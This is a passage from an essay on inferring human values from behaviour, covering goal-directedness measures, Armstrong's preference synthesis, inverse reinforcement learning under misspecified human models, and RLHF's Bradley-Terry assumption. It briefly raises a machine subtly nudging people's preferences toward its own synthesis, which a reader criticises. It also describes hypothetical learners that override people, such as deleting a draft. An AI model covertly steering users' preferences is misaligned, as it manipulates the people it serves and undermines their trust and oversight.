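In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The cheese is worth 1 and its absence −1. The prediction is best at β = log 2, which gives the correct 80 percent probability. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

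A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance. Doing so would assume that agents tend to get what they want, the same assumption that rules out the diner who hates cake.

They also have to decide what the goal may be about. They exclude the agent's own actions, because otherwise any agent that acts consistently would get the maximum score. Even then, the goal with the highest score may not be the right one. In one experiment, they widened a target region in a small simulated world and used the best policies for reaching it. The policies kept heading for the nearest target squares, which made them appear strongly directed at those squares alone, although the reward for the others was just as high.

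Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from further variations on the mouse example that nobody can measure goals objectively. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get it as any other. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In such cases, pursuing a goal looks the same as behaving randomly.

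These three cases are a limited problem for MacDermott and colleagues' score, which they describe as a measure of evidence. They say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. A hungry mouse in an empty corridor still wants cheese, just as a smoker on a long flight may still want a cigarette, but an observer has to look elsewhere for evidence of it.

Looking beyond behavior helps less with Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, may want to eat it now or only to claim it, or may just want to stop being hungry. An experimenter can test each distinction by changing the corridor, but one can always add another condition to the description of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also put two competing mice in the grid. If one moves away from the cheese, the other must decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense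 of smell, so the mice also face the problem of separating values from competence. Each mouse's best move depends on its model of the other, and the calculations soon become intractable.

They don't think looking inside solves the problem either. Different systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so what an observer learns from one may not apply to another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse searching for cheese might be aware only of looking for something yellow. Similarly, two copies of a program that tries to win money at poker have identical code but opposite goals when they play each other.

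Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a neural network's goals can be detected in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted artificial data points into two groups. Raw weights are also hard to interpret, and most researchers who look for beliefs or plans instead examine a network's activations, the signals that pass through it as it works.

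Finding which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to show what it values. As Chalmers points out, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. An observer also has to know whether the system wants an outcome, expects it, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

The best reply to the skeptics so far combines evidence from behavior with evidence from internal representations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids to a goal square. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct from the model's activations where it represented itself, the goal and the walls. The better type of probe identified about 70 to 75 percent of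 squares correctly. The researchers then compared each move with both the real grid and the reconstructed map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some would match by chance, since there are only four possible moves, but the result suggests that the model often pursued the goal sensibly using an imprecise internal map, which behavior alone would not have shown.

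The experiment worked because the researchers already knew the goal, which they had written into the model's instructions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its actions where it believes the food is. With language models, we often know neither the beliefs nor the goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same actions. The probes didn't avoid this problem, because the researchers trained them on grids where they knew the right label for every square.

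In another test, which had no such label, Arghal and colleagues put a key in grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward it. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. It could have mistakenly expected the key to be useful, or it could have come to value keys in themselves, and we can't tell which from a map of the agent, the goal and the walls. It's also uncertain whether the model uses the map that the probes recover. Altering its activations at one layer of the network didn't change its choice of moves, but altering them at all the layers at once did.

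Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. That seems fair. If a measure shows that a system is steering toward something, that may be enough reason to watch it more closely. But a helper deciding whether to bring a smoker cigarettes needs to know much more precisely what the smoker wants, including whether they place a positive or negative value on smoking.

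### Taking people at their word

People's statements about what they want are also behavior. A person's complete policy includes their answer to every question anyone could ask, so the non-identifiability theorem already covers everything they would say. A learner that treats those answers as true reports of the person's values is making a normative assumption.

Armstrong began by assuming that people's expressions of regret reveal what they value. (Regret here means the ordinary feeling, not lost reward as it did earlier.) In his example, someone says they are happy when given a sword and unhappy when given an iPhone. They may prefer the sword, or they may care about neither gift and just enjoy saying those words on those occasions. The assumption rules out the second reading.

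Saying "I want the sword" doesn't establish that a person is rational. They might want the sword, intend to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that they always tell the truth. But if they also try to get the sword whenever they can, this explanation requires a planner that is competent at getting things but says the opposite of what it intends. That planner is more complicated than one that is competent at both. A preference for simpler explanations can therefore help infer what the person values when combined with their words, though it couldn't do so alone.

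The assumption fails when people have other reasons to say what they say. Someone may praise a phone because a beloved relative gave it to them, and one reader imagined a disorder that makes people regret every choice. A designer can add exceptions, but the longer the list grows, the less the inference relies on simplicity. Armstrong also warns against using this assumption alone, since the resulting machine would just minimize regret and might, for example, learn to keep people from complaining.

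The essay *Normative assumptions* considers trusting people's answers in general. This covers far more than regret does, but people lie and are biased about themselves. A designer could train a machine to spot these lies and biases using statements that people have labeled as lies or half-truths, but those labels are human answers too. If we can't trust someone who says "I am not racist", asking them whether they were telling the truth doesn't help much. If other people do the labeling, the machine uses one group's biases to correct another's.

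His next candidates are emotions and the stories people tell about themselves and others, which he calls narratives. He imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment.

- In a quiet classroom, buyers hear a random number before they make an offer.
- The seller compliments some buyers and insults others.
- The seller does the same, but buyers know that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

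Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between, though the change in price could be the same in all three cases. Nobody's feelings or reputation depend on a random number, and few people's stories about themselves include caring about one. These narratives thus provide a view of which differences between situations ought to matter, which logic can't provide. For example, economists show that preferences are irrational by describing a money pump, a series of trades in which a person pays at each step and ends up where they started. One reader of the essay pointed out that someone who enjoyed trading in circles would simply be paying for entertainment. We call such trades a mistake because we don't think people care about trading in circles.

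These judgments also vary. Armstrong concedes that people's narratives are inconsistent and incomplete, and that different cultures would fill the gaps differently. He would have designers first teach a machine to recognize the emotions and narratives they consider important, then let it use these to interpret people's answers. The machine would still learn from human labels. He suspects it would go wrong less often than one that made its own categories, but he reports no experiment comparing the two.

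### Combining what a person wants with what they want to want

Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9 combines a person's inner workings with their testimony. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and methods.

Armstrong's basic unit is a partial preference, which compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. He locates these preferences in people's mental models. They are features of brain activity, so the theorem about behavior doesn't rule out finding them. He acknowledges that this definition is a normative assumption, since nothing forces anyone to accept it.

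Nobody has many of these comparisons in mind at once, so the learner has to ask, or work out what the person would think if asked. But questions can create new preferences. Armstrong therefore allows only short hypothetical questions that don't lead a person far from their current state of mind. He weights each preference by its strength and gives less weight to those about extreme situations, because people's concepts may no longer make sense there.

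The machine then groups similar preferences, extends each group to cover all possible situations, and combines the groups into a utility function using a weighted sum. It also has to remove factual errors. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the machine should count their wishes for happiness and respect, and steer them away from that person.

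People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. In Armstrong's scheme, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Suppose a smoker's wish for a cigarette has a weight of 3 and their wish for healthy lungs has a weight of 2, so the craving outweighs the wish for health. The smoker also wishes they didn't crave cigarettes. If this meta-preference halves the craving's weight to 1.5, the wish for health outweighs the craving. If it lowers the craving's weight by only a tenth, to 2.7, the craving still outweighs the wish for health.

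So the result depends on how much weight meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, should get. Armstrong wants the person's own sense of the trade-off to decide this where possible. He doesn't let meta-preferences win automatically, since a vague wish to fit in shouldn't override a deep love for someone. He admits that designers could synthesize preferences in many ways, but hopes the choice won't matter much because every version would avoid disaster. He may be right about disasters, since hardly anyone's preferences would endorse a world without human company, and almost any way of combining preferences should rule it out. The smoker's case is much closer, so the choice of method could decide the answer.

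The procedure is unfinished. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied it to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and afterward thought there might be a cleaner way to combine them. One reader of the agenda valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but didn't know how to tell which physical systems have them, and couldn't see how standard machine learning would extend that preference to all possible situations. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem, and agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it.

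Armstrong says that the machine constructs the utility function rather than discovering it, which leaves open whether there is any fact for it to match. He also expects that most people would answer "no!" if a machine told them what they really prefer, even if it had followed the procedure perfectly. He suggested involving people in the construction so that they would accept the result more readily. If the result seemed safe enough, he added, we might even want the machine to nudge people's preferences subtly toward it. A reader asked why the machine shouldn't let people change the result instead, and warned that people who discovered the nudging would trust the machine less and resist it more. People who answer "no" may be objecting by reflex to being told what to want, or they may be right, and the machine would need another normative assumption to tell which.

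## What do value learners assume about people, and what happens when they are wrong?

Researchers usually build value learners by assuming a formula for how rewards produce behavior, then using it to infer rewards from behavior. Skalse and Abate (2023) report in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most IRL algorithms use one of three such formulas. All three describe people who are good at getting what they want.

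### Three standard models

Under the optimality model, a person only ever takes actions of the highest value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ Q(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a').$$

Boltzmann rationality, already familiar from the smoker, allows for error:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

The third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people earn a bonus for keeping their choices random. They follow the policy that maximizes

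$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right].$$

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. It equals 0 for someone who always does the same thing and log k for someone who is equally likely to pick any of k options. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) points out that, under suitable assumptions, this model leads to the same equations transport economists use for drivers' route choices.

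The last two models make the same predictions about a single choice but can make different ones about a sequence. Suppose a bakery sells one dish worth 1 point, and a buffet next door has ten dishes worth 0.5 points each. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational diner compares 1 with 0.5 and goes to the bakery 62 percent of the time. With α = 1, a diner who fits the entropy model also values choosing at random among the ten dishes. That makes the buffet worth 0.5 + log 10 = 2.8, and the diner goes to the bakery only 14 percent of the time. So a learner that observes a crowd at the buffet will draw different conclusions about the food depending on its model.

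Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found detectable differences between data from people and data generated by the standard models. Some mismatch is unsurprising, so the question is how much it affects what a learner infers.

### A bias read as a preference

The impatient diner compares the 0.4 points that cake brings at lunch with half of the 0.6 points that salad brings the next day. Salad is better by 0.2 points if both days count equally, but cake looks better to the diner by 0.1. If the diner also makes random errors, with β = 10, the odds of choosing cake are $e^{10 \times 0.1}$, or 2.7 to 1, so the diner takes cake at 73 percent of lunches.

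Suppose a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is given data from these lunches and the correct β. It counts both days equally, so it cannot represent impatience. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it considers only two possibilities, that salad is better by 0.2 points, which is true, or that cake is better by the same amount. The first predicts cake at 12 percent of lunches, and the second predicts it at 88 percent. Each choice of cake multiplies the learner's odds that cake is better by about 7.4, and each choice of salad divides them by the same factor.

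A second learner considers the same two possibilities but correctly assumes that the diner gives tomorrow half as much weight as today. It predicts that the diner will choose cake at 73 percent of lunches if salad is better and at 98 percent if cake is better. Both learners start by treating the two possibilities as equally likely.

| Lunches observed | Cakes taken | Learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality | Learner that knows about the impatience |
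|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3,000 to 1 that cake is better | 400 to 1 that salad is better |
| 100 | 73 | $10^{40}$ to 1 that cake is better | $10^{22}$ to 1 that salad is better |

The first learner's calculations are correct. Observing more lunches only increases its confidence in the wrong answer, because the diner's bias skews the choices in the same direction every day.

It predicted cake at 88 percent of lunches, but the diner chose it at 73 percent, which is a sign that something is wrong. A more flexible learner, one that can fit any difference in value between the two dishes, would lose that sign. It would estimate that cake is better by 0.1 points, which predicts 73 percent exactly. Its 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about 0.06 to 0.14 after 100 lunches, and from 0.096 to 0.104 after 10,000. The true difference is −0.2, so this learner would serve the worse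 dish every day even though it predicts the diner's choices perfectly.

### Building in particular biases

One remedy is to put the bias into the model. Evans and colleagues did this in 2016 for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs, using people who walk through a small simulated town to find lunch. The value of an action a at a delay of d steps is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big],$$

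where U is the person's utility and k sets how impatient they are. The equation leaves open how people expect to choose their next action a′. A naive person expects to go on weighing things as they do now. A sophisticated person knows that nearby pleasures will tempt them.

For example, suppose a donut is worth 6 points and is three steps away, while a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 10 and is five steps away, past the donut store. With k = 1, the donut's discounted value at the start is 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal's is 10/6 = 1.7, so a naive person sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donut's value is 6 and the meal's is 10/3 = 3.3, so they go in. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

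Evans and colleagues wrote a program that takes a person's path and computes the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and random error. They ran it on three lunches, in which the person ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, after a detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A version that didn't model impatience inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the trip to the cafe only as an error.

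Because the true preference was unknown, Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same three lunches, and 54 percent chose the cafe. The reported margin of 7 points includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the cafe despite the donuts. The free-form explanations are better evidence. When 71 people explained a single walk in their own words, they mostly mentioned false beliefs, preferences and temptation, and the program ranked the same three explanations highest. When the walker ended up at the cafe, people often suggested that the walker had been heading for a noodle shop and hadn't known it was closed.

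Agreement with human judges shows that the program interprets people's behavior much as other people do. If the judges share a mistake, the program reproduces it. Evans and colleagues listed finding a different standard as a priority.

Researchers have since modeled other limits in the same way. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats irrational behavior as caused by imperfect memory and infers the memory's flaws from what people do. But it assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) concerns people whose foresight varies with their situation.

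*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies drivers who fail to notice some objects on the road. In one test, the researchers simulated 100 drives by such a driver, then looked for the combination of rewards, random error and discount rate that best fit the drives. Even the best combination did not capture the driver's behavior. This is better than the diner's case, because users can at least see that the model fits badly. A bad fit like this can occur when the learner must choose from a limited set of rewards, but a learner that can assign any reward to any action can always achieve a good fit.

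### Learning the bias from data

Choosing a bias by hand can also lead a learner to infer the wrong values. Shah and colleagues return to their graduate student, who underestimated how long a paper would take and missed the deadline. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

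A 2019 study tested whether a machine could learn a person's bias instead of assuming it. The learner used a neural network that imitates planning, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy. If the rewards are known, training can adjust the network to match how a person plans, and if the network is fixed, training can adjust the rewards instead. The study simulated twelve kinds of people on maps of 14 by 14 squares. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of the twelve kinds also made random errors. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations.

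The learner needed assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. Every version assumed that people plan the same way on all the maps. One version also got the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Another got no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal, so it started from a network trained to plan optimally. Shah and colleagues then let a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the attainable true reward it earned.

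| How the learner modeled people | Share of attainable reward, average over all twelve |
|---|---|
| as optimal | 67.0% |
| as Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| learned from demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| learned, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% |
| learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows what we would expect from the theorem, but the same experiment also had a less obvious result. The learner with no starting assumption was the worst at inferring what people wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. For people who planned optimally, it predicted 72 percent of their moves on new maps, while the learner that started by assuming optimal planning predicted 64 percent.

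Learning the bias also required a neural network that only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, a learner using an exact planning method recovered rewards worth 98 percent of the maximum, while one using the neural network got about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning people's biases. Better networks could reduce the loss, but the method would still need the 7,000 known rewards.

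The exact method also shows that some mistakes about people matter much more than others. The method assumed that people make no random errors. It still earned 96 percent when applied to naive hyperbolic discounters, but it earned 9 percent when applied to people whose only fault was random error.

### Biases that help the learner

Section by section, the literature had treated bias as an obstacle. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can also be a source of information, if the learner knows about it. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard description of perfect planning:

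$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

Changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time produces different biases. Distorting the probabilities P gives optimism or an illusion of control, transforming the reward r gives loss aversion, and lowering the discount factor γ gives short-sightedness. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality.

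Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 random environments, with 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew the bias and its strength. For every bias except loss aversion, the learner inferred the reward better from a person with the bias at some strength than from a perfectly rational person.

A driving simulation shows why. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four reward functions tested. The learner gained only 0.004 units of information from watching them, but needed 1.39 to identify the reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by going off the road if they cared a lot about speed. The learner gained 0.70 units from watching the three-step drivers, about half of what it needed.

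The benefit depends on the learner knowing the person's bias. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality but the person had a different bias, the learner could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the behavior. In one case, a person who could see only four steps ahead walked to a small nearby reward because a larger one was out of sight. The learner concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the other.

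But rough knowledge of the person's bias often helped. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that made the Boltzmann assumption. A learner also did better if it knew that the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues simulated all these people because checking a learner's inferences about real people would require knowing what those people truly value. Researchers would need another method to find that out, and it would make assumptions of its own. The results therefore show what happens if people have one of the biases in the study, but not which biases real people have.

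### How wrong can the model be?

Simulations cover only the mistakes that someone thinks to test. Skalse and Abate ask more generally whether a mostly accurate behavioral model guarantees a mostly accurate reward function. They warn that if it doesn't, misspecification may be "practically insurmountable".

Let g be the way a person really turns rewards into behavior, and f the learner's model of it. The person has the true reward R\* and follows the policy g(R\*). With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward $R_h$ that explains this policy under its own model:

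$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model f is robust to g if every reward $R_h$ that the learner could settle on is close enough to R\*, whatever R\* is. Skalse and Abate (2023) consider two meanings of "close enough". The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Differences it tolerates while still finding the best policies | Differences it tolerates while still ranking all policies |
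|---|---|---|
| optimality | none | none, and it can fail even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, as long as the best actions are the most likely ones in every state | a wrong value of β |
| maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong value of α |

The optimality model tolerates no departure from its assumptions because it treats the actions a person takes as exactly the best ones. A person departs from the model only if, for some reward, they take an action that isn't among the best or never take one that is. For that reward, the learner gets the list of best actions wrong. For example, a diner who prefers cake but absentmindedly takes salad once a month will look to this learner like someone who finds the two equally good.

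The Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best action if the person chooses it most often, because the model always gives the most frequent action the highest value. The person's errors can otherwise follow any pattern, provided that every action has some chance of occurring. The model gets the impatient diner wrong because salad is the better choice but the diner chooses it less than half the time. It also gets wrong anyone whose bias is strong enough to make a mistake their usual behavior, such as a daily smoker who wants to quit.

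A wrong β does no harm because it only changes the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value by the same number, so a person with reward R and β = 10 behaves exactly like one with reward 2R and β = 5. This holds only if β is positive, as the example of the smoker with β = −1 showed.

Mistakes about the discount factor are far more dangerous. Suppose a smoker discounts at γ = 0.91, smoking is better for them by 1 point, and β = 1, so they smoke on 73 percent of days. If the learner assumes γ = 0.90, the smoker's behavior fits a reward function in which a cigarette gives 181 points today and takes away 200 tomorrow, since 181 − 0.90 × 200 = 1. A helper that uses this reward function to plan at the smoker's real discount factor calculates 181 − 0.91 × 200 = −1, so it takes the cigarettes away.

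The general cause is potential shaping. A model with discount factor $\gamma_1$ can't detect an added reward of $\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. At another discount factor $\gamma_2$, the same reward splits into two parts:

$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big(\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s').$$

The first part is shaping that leaves the optimal policy at $\gamma_2$ unchanged, but the second is a real reward for reaching s′. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough Φ makes the second part outweigh everything else.

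*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that if a model's predictions don't change under potential shaping and its discount factor is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be less than 0.5 from the true one. All three standard models have predictions that don't change under potential shaping, and economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

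The same holds for the dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, and here the cause is redistribution. If a learner puts the chance of a bad morning after smoking at 50 percent when the smoker plans with 51 percent, it can't rule out the 1,000-point shifts between good and bad mornings described earlier. The learner's model has to contain the probabilities the smoker plans with, even if they are inaccurate.

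Skalse and Abate's last result concerns small errors of any kind. They prove that a model whose predictions are always nearly right is guaranteed to give a nearly right reward if and only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

A diner who is nearly indifferent between cake and salad shows why. If cake is better by 0.001 points, a diner with β = 10 chooses it at 50.25 percent of lunches. If salad is better by the same amount, the diner chooses cake at 49.75 percent. The two preferences are exact opposites, so the distance between them is 1, but the behavior differs by only half a percentage point. Serving this diner the wrong dish does little harm, since it leaves them only 0.001 points worse off, but the distance measure ignores how strong a preference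 is. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that others might allow weaker guarantees.

This explanation doesn't apply to the discount result, but that result does rely on extreme rewards. The learner in the example gave the wrong advice because it assigned a cigarette a next-day penalty of 200 points. If it had been limited to penalties of at most 10 points, its error of 0.01 in the discount factor could have shifted the comparison by at most 0.1 points, and its advice would have been right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove more generally that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but they also give conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

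Skalse and Abate object that these conditions seldom hold. One condition is that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. Another is strong log-concavity, a technical condition, and Hong and Bhatia leave open whether it holds in typical cases. Skalse and Abate agree, however, that restricting the set of possible rewards in advance could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still includes the true reward.

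So the theorems show that a learner can't rely on the accuracy of its behavioral model alone. It also needs information about what people are likely to want, such as that nobody has 200-point coughs, and it can't learn that from the same behavior. The theorems don't show that a slightly wrong model usually gives badly wrong values, and the simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't.

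### Mistakes about a person's options

A choice reveals a preference only in comparison with the options the person turned down. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

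With the numbers from the diner's case, a robot that considers a preference of fixed size in either direction would move from even odds to 7.4 to 1 that the shopper prefers the flashy packet. It should stay at even odds, because a shopper who sees only one packet will buy it under either preference, so the purchase is no evidence of which one they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind in simulated grids, where a person demonstrates a route and a robot infers how much they mind crossing lava. In one grid, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that finished there. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person's route crossed lava, and the robot drew badly wrong conclusions from it. Acting on those conclusions lost 0.666 points, a third of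 the reward for reaching the goal.

Most mistakes in the randomized tests did no damage. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot's beliefs rarely shifted enough to change its route. Some mistakes helped. Freedman and colleagues prove that the gains and losses cancel on average if the person would pick the same option from the real set and the set the robot imagines, and if either set is equally likely to be the real one.

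The worst losses came when the person's real options and the options the robot assumed each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was one that only the robot thought was available. Suppose a canteen offers only cake and chips, and a diner who would rather have soup or salad takes the cake. If the robot believes the options were cake, soup and salad, it infers that the diner prefers cake to the other two, which is the opposite of what the diner wants.

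Transport researchers face this problem on a large scale, because a road network contains an enormous number of overlapping routes between two places and nobody records which ones a driver considered. Tran and colleagues note that analysts who generate a list of plausible routes can get inconsistent estimates of drivers' preferences unless they correct for how they made the list. Some models avoid the list by treating a trip as a series of choices at junctions, but they still assume that drivers consider every road.

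The learner can also lack information that the person had. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something they saw in the patient but never entered in the record. To a learner that has only the record, a good decision looks like a mistake or a strange preference. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) assume that the expert chose well and calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. The size of the change suggests how much may be missing from the record. The method can't show that the expert was right, because it assumes that from the start.

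### People who are still learning

The models so far describe people whose way of choosing stays fixed. But someone who has just joined a film service tries many genres before discovering they like thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to their taste. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning what they like.

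They first assume only that the person eventually stops losing much by their choices. If the best action is worth $R_{\max}$ points and the person takes actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, then

$$T\,R_{\max} - \big(R^*(a_1) + \dots + R^*(a_T)\big) \le f(T),$$

where f(T) grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per choice shrinks toward zero. Economists and computer scientists call this no-regret learning. It says nothing about how the person learns, which makes it a much weaker assumption than Boltzmann rationality.

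The no-regret assumption is too weak to reveal a person's full preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inference, there is a no-regret person for whom the method's average error never shrinks. Their proof uses a viewer who watches a thriller every night. Thrillers may be worth 1 point to this viewer and everything else 0, or all genres may be worth the same. The viewer loses nothing by watching thrillers in either case, and the observer sees the same choices. Every night, the observer's guess must therefore be far from at least one of the two possible rewards.

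This viewer has nothing left to learn, so the difficulty is again the ambiguity of optimal behavior. The theorem also shows that watching a person's whole learning process does not always remove this ambiguity, since some people happen to start with their favorite.

The observer can still find the person's best action by assuming that whatever the person did last is worth 1 point and everything else is worth 0. Someone who acts on these values copies the person one step behind, and so loses at most 1 point more than the person did. This is enough for a service to recommend another thriller, but it doesn't help the service choose between a comedy and a documentary when there are no thrillers left.

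Under stronger assumptions, an observer can recover the person's full preferences. Suppose the person always chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to their current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate converges to the truth. The observer can then treat the person's overall action frequencies as if they came from someone who had known the rewards from the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error goes to zero, at a rate that depends on how fast the person learns and how rarely they take their least favorite action.

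For example, suppose cake really is better by 0.1 points for an unbiased diner with β = 10. The diner, who is new to the restaurant, picks at random for the first 100 lunches, then takes cake 73 percent of the time. The observer estimates the difference at 0.05 points after 200 lunches, 0.089 after 1,000, and 0.099 after 10,000. The early lunches still bias the estimate, but by less and less as they become a smaller share of the record.

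Here more data corrects the error because the newcomer's mistakes fade with experience, as the guarantee assumes, whereas for the impatient diner it only made the learner more confident in a wrong answer. If a person keeps taking more cake than they want, the observer will count the habit as part of their taste. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that real people may never fit the Boltzmann formula exactly, since it requires them to know the value of every option perfectly and then choose among the options at random. They leave the modeling of people with more realistic limits to later work.

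## What do language models trained on human preferences assume about people?

The Boltzmann model is most widely used to train chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but doesn't make it answer questions the way people would like. Many developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they choose. The learner now infers people's values from which of two answers they click.

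### From clicks to scores

Suppose someone who has smoked for twenty years asks a chatbot whether it is still worth quitting. The chatbot writes two answers. One reassures the smoker that plenty of people smoke into old age. The other explains that quitting would still help and suggests how to start. A rater then picks the answer they prefer.

After collecting many such comparisons, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score. According to Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, reward models usually learn these scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

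$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_0$ for the question x, and r is the score. An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

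Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. They still assume a single underlying reward, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic check of the answer.

The Bradley-Terry formula is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, so it is a behavioral model of the rater. It assumes that each click is a noisy report of the score and that raters tend to choose the better answer.

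### What the comparisons leave open

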